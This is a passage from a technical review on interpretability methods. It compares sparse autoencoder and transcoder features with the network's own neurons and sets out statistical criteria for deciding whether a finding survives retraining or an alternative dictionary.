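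JumpReLU allows a fairer comparison because its explained variance is close to TopK's at the same L0. Interpolating between the TopK rows gives about 0.888 at an L0 of 58, and JumpReLU is roughly 0.4 percentage points lower, just inside the half-point tolerance suggested earlier. Its unstable share is 3.4%, against about 9% for TopK, so part of the instability comes from TopK rather than the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that extra penalties leave fewer near-equivalent solutions for training to reach. If so, greater agreement shows that the penalty favors some of these solutions over others, which it could do whether or not the network uses the favored directions more than the alternatives.

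Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found the reverse, with scores of 0.47 for ReLU and 0.82 for TopK. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs had many more features that were almost never active. Training hardly moves such features from their random starting directions, which may explain the low score.

In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. That figure is for one layer of one network. With 16,384 features, the share was 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B and 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47% when the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features.

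### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size with stitching experiments, which insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features. In the second smallest, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than when it was inactive, about twice the increase for the larger SAE. The smaller dictionary had left out much of this information rather than dividing it differently.

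Other features in the larger dictionary replaced existing ones. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288, first adding the new features and then swapping groups of old features for their finer counterparts. Both the additions and the swaps reduced the error on average, and the swaps usually reduced L0 as well.

They also trained a small SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to see whether those directions were combinations of other directions. The small SAE represented each one with about four of its 2,304 parts. A feature for the Android operating system, for example, split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE with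 3,072 features, but they explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

These dictionaries differ in quality. Their squared error falls from 2.72 for the smallest to 1.14 for the largest, while their L0 stays between 35 and 44. Leask and colleagues show that a claim such as "the network has a single unit for Android" depends on the dictionary's size, but not that two equally good dictionaries of the same size would disagree about it.

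### Concepts that an SAE's design excludes

Every run of an SAE can make the same error, as the example of dogs and labradors showed. The most direct evidence of this comes from Hindupur and colleagues, who built data that violated the assumptions of particular SAEs.

In their first experiment, each cluster of points in a plane represents a concept. A straight line can separate each outer cluster from the rest, but not the inner clusters, which lie closer to the origin. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it should be able to isolate only the outer clusters. For an outer cluster, the best feature in each SAE reached a perfect F1 score of 1, but for an inner cluster, no feature exceeded about 0.5 at any level of sparsity.

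The second experiment tested TopK's assumption that every concept needs the same number of features. Five clusters in 128 dimensions had similar total variance but filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more features for the larger clusters and kept the error low for nearly all of them.

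Suppose a researcher used a ReLU SAE on the first dataset and concluded that no single feature represents the inner cluster. Every rerun would probably support this conclusion, even though it would be an artefact of the flat boundary. Findings that a network lacks a certain feature, or that two concepts share one, are especially prone to this error.

Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Its encoder measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned points, and turns the distances into non-negative strengths that add up to 1. SpaDE had a perfect F1 score for both kinds of cluster. It also had perfect F1 scores for the parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, where the best scores for ReLU and JumpReLU were lower. On activations from DINOv2, an image model, its features were the most specific for all ten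 classes of photograph, with perfect scores for a few of them.

These tests favour SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one concept. Language-model activations often combine several, and because SpaDE's strengths add up to 1, it would have the same problem with a French question as soft clustering does. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't present SpaDE as the best SAE for every purpose. It is useful for testing a finding because it fails in different cases from the standard designs.

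### Making the runs agree

Several groups have tried to remove the variation between training runs. Higher agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that the new features are better, because any rule that always selects the same dictionary produces perfect agreement. To show that, the features also have to do better on a test that doesn't reward agreement.

Archetypal SAEs come closest to passing such a test. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over millions of activations is impractical, so they first reduce the data to 32,000 k-means centres, the rows of a matrix *C*, and learn

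$$D = WC + \Lambda, \qquad W \geq 0, \quad \text{each row of } W \text{ sums to } 1, \quad \|\Lambda\|^2 \leq \delta$$

where the rows of *D* are the directions and Λ lets them move slightly away from the averages. On DINOv2, the average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while explained variance hardly changed (89.3% against 89.5%).

Some of this agreement comes from the setup. The centres stay fixed during training, and the published pseudocode initialises *W* as the identity matrix, so runs with the same centres also start from the same directions. Repeating the experiment with new centres for each run would show how much of the agreement depends on sharing centres.

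Fel and colleagues do offer independent evidence. They made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether some feature was active exactly when a given object was present. On DINOv2, archetypal SAEs were about 95% accurate, compared with 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would score between 56% and 80%, so the difference is larger than it looks. Archetypal directions were also usually closer to the directions that image classifiers use to separate classes, although with small dictionaries and a loose limit δ they sometimes did worse than TopK. So for image models, the constraint seems to do more than fix an arbitrary choice. It is unclear whether this holds for language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstructions.

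A penalty on large SAE weights gives a less convincing improvement. When Jedryszek and Crook added one to their TopK SAEs, the shared portion of the active dictionary rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in the comparison with 40 active features per token. The number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by shrinking the dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that smaller size for comparison.

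They also report that pushing activations along a feature's direction changed the model's text in the expected way 13.0% of the time for the penalised SAE, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary one. These rates leave out features without a valid description, which made up 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised SAE and none of the 300 from the ordinary one. If those features are counted as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 8.0%.

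Another approach orders the features. As Gerasimov and colleagues describe it, such an SAE must reconstruct the activation as well as it can with only the first few features, then with a longer list, and so on. This removes some of the freedom to rearrange features, but it can also change their directions. For the toy layer's five inputs, (3, 0), (1, 0), (0, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 2), the original axes give a squared error of 14 with one feature and 0 with two, for a total of 14. Tilting the first feature 19 degrees towards the other axis gives errors of 11.5 and 1.1, for a lower total of 12.6. Different training runs could then produce the same tilted direction only because of the ordering rule.

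*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* describes two ways to combine several SAEs and keep all their features instead of choosing among them. Bagging averages the reconstructions of independently trained SAEs, and boosting trains each new SAE on the error left by the previous ones. With eight SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average similarity between a feature and its best match in other runs was 0.63 for bagging and 0.58 for boosting, compared with 0.27 for a single SAE with the same total number of features.

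Bagging can raise this score without making any single feature more reliable, because a feature with a reappearance rate of 0.25 has a 90% chance of appearing in at least one of eight new SAEs. When the researchers removed the 20 features most related to gender, to stop a classifier from using gender to guess professions, bagging helped less than the single large SAE did, possibly because similar features remained. A bagged ensemble is still a useful source of candidates for testing a finding, as long as one compares its member SAEs separately.

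Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one that started from random directions and was trained just as briefly. Stability can therefore improve with little loss of accuracy, but this method requires training several SAEs first.

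In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues examined, every feature selected for this dictionary began with a reappearance rate of about 0.3 or more, but further training moved some of them to directions that few other SAEs contained. They conclude that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. The features that most runs share are the ones that training reaches most reliably, but the training objective can still favour others.

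## Comparing learned features with the network's own neurons

Every alternative dictionary so far was trained, so each depends on an objective and a starting point that an analyst chose. A network's own neurons depend on neither, because they are fixed before anyone analyses the network. If a finding made with learned features also holds for neurons, it is much less likely to result from the analyst's training objective.

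### A basis set by the architecture

Most current language models use gated neurons. If *x* is the input to a feed-forward block, neuron *i* computes a number $a_i$, and the block adds up fixed directions $d_i$ weighted by these numbers:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = w_i^{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \quad u_i = w_i^{\text{up}} \cdot x, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so $g_i$ acts as a gate. The value of $a_i$ can be positive or negative because $u_i$ can, and researchers often treat the two signs ("poles") as separate features.

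The nonlinear function fixes the axes. For example, ReLU turns the values (1, −1) of two neurons into (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values are (1.41, 0), ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotated network computes a different function. We can still reorder the neurons, or double $u_i$ and halve $d_i$, but the definition of "identifiable" already allows these harmless changes.

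The residual stream has no such anchor. Each layer reads from it with some matrix *W* and writes to it with some matrix *V*. Take any rotation *Q*, and replace *x* by *Qx*, every *W* by $WQ^\top$ and every *V* by *QV*. Each layer then reads

$$WQ^\top Q x = Wx$$

exactly as before. The normalisation between layers depends only on the vector's length, once we fold its learned scales into *W*, so the network's predictions are the same although every coordinate has changed. This also applies to a feed-forward block's output, which goes straight into the residual stream.

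The architecture therefore determines where the nonlinearity acts, but training determines whether a concept sits on one neuron or is spread over hundreds. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where more compression is needed, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If that is right, good results with neurons are no reason to stop using learned dictionaries on the residual stream.

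The formula above also shows that a feed-forward block already contains a dictionary for its own output. The directions $d_i$ outnumber the output's dimensions, typically by several times, and they reconstruct the output perfectly. But the dictionary isn't sparse, because almost every neuron has a non-zero value on every token. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the strongest neurons on each token and compared the result with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block from its input to its output. On the open model Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons left more than 100% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the mean. After they trained one linear map to correct the pruned output, the neurons still explained much less variance than transcoders but kept the model's predictions closer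 to the original. By the standards proposed earlier, neurons pass on the effect on predictions but fail on reconstruction, so they are not strictly an equally good alternative.

### Tracing a behaviour through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues compare the two kinds of unit by the size of the circuit each needs. Their main task is subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the score *m* is how strongly it favours "have" over "has". The researchers rank all units by their estimated effect on *m*, keep the top *k* as the circuit *C*, and hold every other unit at its average value. They then compute

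$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average. Completeness is the same fraction with the circuit held at its average and everything else left running. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If the whole model favours the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6, the rest alone by 0.4 and the empty model by 0, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

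Earlier comparisons made neurons look bad partly because they treated the coordinates of the block's output, which are arbitrary, as the neurons. Switching to the real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a small advantage, which disappeared when the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's effect. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, averaged over four sentence patterns. The SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, so the comparison was fair to the SAEs. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

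The figure of 200 overstates the number of distinct neurons, because a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice. But the task is unusually narrow. The score compares two forms of one verb, so anything the model does that favours both forms equally cancels out. Predicting the verb itself may take far more than 200 neurons.

The researchers also reproduced a well-known finding that others had made with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model seemed to go through an intermediate step, "Texas", before reaching "Austin". In a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the automatic search found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the groups from the earlier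 work.

This match partly results from the selection, since someone who knows which groups to expect can probably find some of them among 257 descriptions. The interventions are better evidence. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, and steering every group except "state" changed its top answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

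### How many things one neuron does

A circuit can be small even if each of its neurons also does unrelated jobs elsewhere. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers overestimated how common such neurons are and misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped produce the original work and is now at Goodfire, retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%.

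Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars, which separated into particular kinds of car in larger versions. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated concepts instead. Cammarata attributes most remaining oddities to neurons expanding to detect related inputs. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

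Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a reader who sees only the inputs to a "diy" neuron would count two jobs, while a reader who accepts the account of how the neuron grew would count one.

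Even if superposition were completely refuted, neurons wouldn't necessarily be the right units. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons also look mixed when features are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the 45-degree turn of Shi and colleagues. The argument from InceptionV1 doesn't rule this out. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. Hilton could be right even if each neuron represented a single feature, since someone can know what each part does without knowing how millions of them work together.

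Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more systematically in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and grouped activations with similar roles into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

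AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Using it, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to rule out when a neuron responds to one word. A harder test removed the neuron and substituted the values the description predicted for each token. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

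These scores alone don't show that neurons are special, because nearly random SAE directions also earned high interpretability scores in the tests described earlier. Random directions need to be scored on the same tests for comparison, and Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines alongside their analysis of modes. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a toy setting, where small trained networks developed neurons that specialise in one cluster of the data. After the researchers randomised the directions of the neurons' weights, effectively none passed the same threshold for specialisation.

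However, random directions are a fairly weak baseline. In a block with 4,096 neurons, a random direction gives each neuron a weight of about 1/64, so even a very active neuron can easily have little effect on the total. If neurons are active sparsely at all, they should do better than random directions. Such a result shows that the neuron axes are better than a typical choice, but it does not show whether some learned dictionary is better still.

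Two posts from Anthropic look at what neurons write instead of what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases, though its inputs look unrelated and its automatic description doesn't mention this output. Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

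That 1% covers only what happens at once, so a neuron could serve one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another without adding to it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) give some reason to expect this in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. They split the weights of single neurons into several "vocabulary channels", each tied to its own set of words, and can remove one channel while leaving the others. A neuron may therefore be the smallest unit the nonlinearity acts on but not the smallest unit of meaning.

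The second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares neurons with trained tools. The researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search but usually less well than trained classifiers. For steering, they did about as well as trained methods. That is a good result for a method that needs no training, but it does little to settle which units the network uses, since quite different directions can control the same behaviour.

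### Larger models and other kinds of text

The 2.9% result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same limit on the rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models need more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, for example, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow.

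| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the increase comes from larger models having more layers. But the number of neurons needed per layer on each token also rises, from about 780 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 4,600 in the largest, which has 62 layers. Transcoders and SAEs often use around 64 features. Which of the two trends matters depends on the purpose. For someone who wants to read everything that contributes to one prediction, the number of neurons matters, and its growth makes the task harder in larger models.

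inneratom-ai also recounted Goodfire's own model. Goodfire had left one expert, which processes every token, out of the pruning. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the neurons together and keeps the strongest. And in two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective. The Goodfire model's router depends much less on which token it receives, so the same explanation may not apply there.

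The results of the comparison may also depend on the choice of text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that explanations are most useful where a model's behaviour is new, and asks for tests on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts and attempts to break a model's safeguards. This objection concerns the scope of the evidence, and nobody has yet shown that neurons do worse on such text. It also applies to learned dictionaries, since the GPT-2 features behaved differently on French text. A finding that reappears in neurons has therefore passed a test on only one collection of text, which would not reveal a weakness that neurons and learned features share on other text.

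### Does the same finding reappear?

Shabalin and Piotrowski come closest to a direct comparison, because they took two published findings, one about features and one about neurons, and looked for each in the other kind of unit. Anthropic researchers had found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active at particular positions along a line of text and help the model predict line breaks. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear transcoder features of this kind in one layer, and seven of them followed the activity of a single neuron. Earlier work had also traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In open transcoders for that model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

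Transcoder features often match individual neurons. The researchers call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features make up 6 to 37% of the dictionary, a share that rises with model size, and account for 58 to 83% of all feature activations. Chance can't explain these matches, since a random direction in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest of its 20,480 neuron poles. The training objective doesn't explicitly favor them either, since it contains no term that refers to neurons.

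Neuron features are also more likely than other features to reappear when a transcoder is retrained. When two TopK transcoders, each with about 32,000 features, differed only in their random start, roughly 94% of the neuron features in one had a close match in the other, compared with 9% of the remaining features. With a million features, the figures were 91% and 1%. So, at least in transcoders, much of the instability described in the previous section may come from features that don't correspond to neurons.

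Those other features may be poorly trained rather than arbitrary, since many of them had barely moved from their random starting directions. In the million-feature transcoder, slightly more than half of the recurring features had no matching neuron, and JumpReLU transcoders also had many such features. Something other than neurons is therefore reproducible too, but nobody has yet explained what it is.

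The starting point can also bring learned features closer to the neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski began training with the neurons' own directions instead of random ones, the share of features whose input direction had a similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoder reached the same loss in less time. A search for alternatives is meant to find pairs of dictionaries like these, with very different contents but equal loss, so we can't use the loss to decide which one describes the network better.

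Some findings about transcoder features do not hold for individual neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature's top example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never did. Yet the neurons' activity separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly. Similarly, Gemma 3 4B has no single neuron for "red" at the layer they studied. It uses three neurons that also respond to other things, while some transcoder features combine two to four neurons to represent "red" cleanly. In both cases the neurons contain the information, and only the claim that it has its own unit fails. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents these extra concepts as units. One reason for doubt is that the transcoder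 only modestly matches the real block in how small input changes affect the output, and neuron features account for nearly all of that match.

When a finding holds for both neurons and learned features, the conclusion it supports depends on how the units match. If a feature reads and writes along the same directions as a neuron, both methods have found the same unit, which is much stronger evidence that this unit performs the computation than either method provides alone. The "Texas" groups match only in their descriptions and effects, and they come from two different models. This match supports the claim that models take an intermediate step through the state, but not the claim that any particular feature is the unit that carries out that step. The neurons and the transcoder features may simply be two adequate descriptions of it.

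Even an exact match between transcoder features and neurons is limited evidence, because each responds to a weighted sum of its inputs and writes along one fixed direction. If the model represents the days of the week as a circle, both will divide the circle into pieces, and they may well divide it in the same places.

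## Judging whether a finding survives

The finding "this feature represents French text and drives French output" refers to a unit in one dictionary. To check it in another dictionary, researchers must first decide what would count as the same finding there.

### Restating the finding

A feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. To be tested in other dictionaries, a finding needs a rule for selecting the relevant features in any dictionary, a measurement, and a threshold for deciding whether the claim holds. For the French finding, the rule could be to select the features that rank highest on the language score Deng and colleagues used. The researcher then removes those features and measures how much the model's loss rises on each language. It makes sense to run this procedure on the original dictionary first, to check that it reproduces the original finding.

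Restating a finding also reveals vague terms. Deng and colleagues found that a French noun activates the French feature less after a Spanish phrase than alone. Two dictionaries may agree on French articles but disagree on mixed text like this, so the researcher must decide whether a French word in a Spanish sentence counts as French text.

The rule should leave no room for judgement after the results are known. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) shows how to do this for circuits. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the two-name task described earlier, using different combinations of defensible settings. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the computation happens and how many components it involves. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 41% gave the statement "early layers, distributed" and 28% gave "late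 layers, sparse". Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time.

That figure overstates the disagreement between good explanations. Mahale did not require the circuits to be equally good, and their accuracy ranged from about 51% for some sizes to 95% for others. The statements also mention size, so circuits of different sizes often disagree for that reason alone. Among circuits of equal size, the disagreement falls to 27%.

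The discovered circuits disagreed more than random circuits across all sizes (73% against 68%), but less at equal size (27% against 42%). Large random circuits touch every component of the network, so they all lead to the same statement and look stable. Averages over dictionaries of different sizes could mislead in the same way.

### Which claims a new dictionary can overturn

The measured effect of a fixed direction *d* does not depend on the choice of dictionary, because the experiment involves only the network and the vector. If removing *d* raises the loss on French text by 0.4 nats, it does so whether or not *d* appears in any other dictionary. A second dictionary can only cast doubt on interpretations of this result, such as the claim that *d* is the network's unit for French.

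Claims about a single direction are the easiest to overturn, because a rotation within a small subspace can replace that direction with another without making the decomposition worse. Claims about the subspace survive such rotations, and only a dictionary that represents the French information outside the subspace can overturn them. But they become less informative as the subspace grows, and a claim about the whole activation space is trivially true.

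Claims about the number or list of features are also fragile, because features split and merge. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a real language model, one concept usually corresponds to several SAE units and one unit to several concepts. A claim like "there are two French features" should therefore at least come with the dictionary's size and L0. A claim that no feature exists for something is even weaker, since a single good dictionary with such a feature would refute it.

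How much stability a reader needs depends on the purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, suggest the weakest guarantee that would do for each of several tasks. A yes-or-no classifier that reads feature strengths *z* with weights *w* doesn't depend on the basis at all, because for any rotation *R*

$$w^\top z = (R^\top w)^\top (R^\top z)$$

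and new weights undo the change. Steering may need only the right subspace, whereas editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual features. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that readers could take roughly half as stronger than the methods supported.

### The French finding in ten dictionaries

The numbers in this example are invented. A TopK dictionary has 32,768 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Two of its features score above a fixed cutoff for French, and both are active on nearly all French text. The finding concerns the stronger one, whose direction is *d*.

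The researchers produce ten alternatives with the same size and L0. Six are reruns with new random seeds, and four come from a search that penalises similarity to the two French features. The variance each one explains is within half a percentage point of the first dictionary's, both overall and on French text. An eleventh candidate meets the overall tolerance but leaves twice as much variance on French text unexplained, so the researchers discard it.

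For each dictionary, they take the plane spanned by the two features with the highest French scores. If *Q* has two perpendicular columns of length 1 that span this plane, they remove it from every activation with

$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

The result is the same for any two directions that span the plane. Removing two overlapping directions one after the other would leave part of the plane behind.

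| Dictionary | Best match with *d* (cosine) | Overlap with the first French plane | Rise in loss on French (nats) | Largest rise on another language (nats) | French features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dictionary | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Rerun 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Rerun 2 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Rerun 3 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 3 |
| Rerun 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 2 |
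| Rerun 5 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 2 |
| Rerun 6 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 3 |
| Search 1 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Search 2 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 3 |
| Search 3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Search 4 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 2 |

The researchers had fixed the threshold for each claim in advance.

| Claim | Threshold | Holds in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* is the direction for French | match of at least 0.7 | 4 of 10 | not settled by the quality criteria |
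| French information lies in this plane | overlap of at least 0.8 | 10 of 10 | survives |
| Removing the French plane harms French | rise of at least 0.3 | 10 of 10 | survives |
| Removing it spares other languages | no rise above 0.05 | 9 of 10 | not settled |
| There are exactly two French features | count of 2 | 6 of 10 | not settled |

The six dictionaries without a match for *d* still describe almost the same plane, using different directions. The researchers can therefore still claim that this plane carries information about French and that the model needs it to predict French text. They should not claim that *d* itself is the network's French feature unless they have other evidence.

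Search 2 shows why it helps to split "drives French output" into two claims. Removing the plane it found also harms Spanish, perhaps because that plane tilts towards something the two languages share. Removing the first dictionary's plane spared Spanish, and that measurement still holds, but a researcher who had started with Search 2 would have reported a less specific effect.

### What success and failure allow one to conclude

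A claim can be true even if it fails in another, equally good decomposition. The network may really use *d* as a unit, even though explained variance and sparsity can't distinguish *d* from the alternatives. But the original evidence is then too weak to support the claim, and whoever makes it needs evidence of another kind.

Agreement between decompositions is also limited as evidence when they share a design. All ten alternatives in the example are TopK SAEs, so a claim that holds in all of them has in effect passed only one test of that design. They would share any error that comes from it, such as the missed concepts that Hindupur and colleagues described.

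A further check, recommended in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), is to run the full analysis on networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If the effect is stronger in the trained network than in all of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Even a random network would respond differently to French and English words, so for the French finding, the comparison shows how much of the effect comes from training.

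When a feature never reappears, the number of runs limits the conclusion. If its true reappearance rate is *p*, the chance of missing it in all of *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 10 runs this is about 26%, and for 95 runs, the number of comparisons Gerasimov and colleagues made, it is about 3%. The same formula gives a lower bound when a feature reappears in every run. Its true rate is at least 74% for 10 runs and at least 97% for 95.

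When a feature has a match in only some of a few runs, its true match rate remains very uncertain. In the example, *d* has a match in four of the six reruns, which is compatible with any rate from about 22% to 96%. The four searched dictionaries can't narrow this range because the researchers did not draw them at random. When researchers screen many features, some can also be missing from every run by luck alone. If 1,000 features each had a true rate of 26%, about 50 of them would be missing from all 10 runs.

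These bounds also apply only to the training procedure that produced the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the starting point. Their rates also depend on the matching threshold. When they raised it, the share of stable features fell for every type of SAE. More reruns can't put a bound on dictionaries that ordinary training never reaches. If a deliberate search for such dictionaries finds none, the researcher can rule out only the kinds that the same search has found in cases where they were known to exist.

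### When two interpretations are equivalent

Two dictionaries can lead to explanations that look different but describe the same computation. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if they have the same implementations. To measure approximate equivalence, they find the distance from each implementation of either interpretation to the nearest implementation of the other, and take the largest of these distances.

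By this criterion, "one unit carries French" and "two units carry French between them" are not equivalent, even though both fit the activations. A network whose later layer applies a threshold to each of two units separately would implement only the second description. But two pairs of directions that span the same plane give equivalent interpretations if the claim is only that the plane carries French.

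Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence between two networks by sampling:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether a variant's activations are at least as similar to those of another variant of the same network as to those of a variant of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other.
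3. Make this comparison once from each network's side, and repeat the whole procedure *n* times.

If *s* is the number of comparisons in which the variant from the same network is at least as similar, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the interpretations are equivalent, variants of the same network should win about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is near 1. If they always win, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

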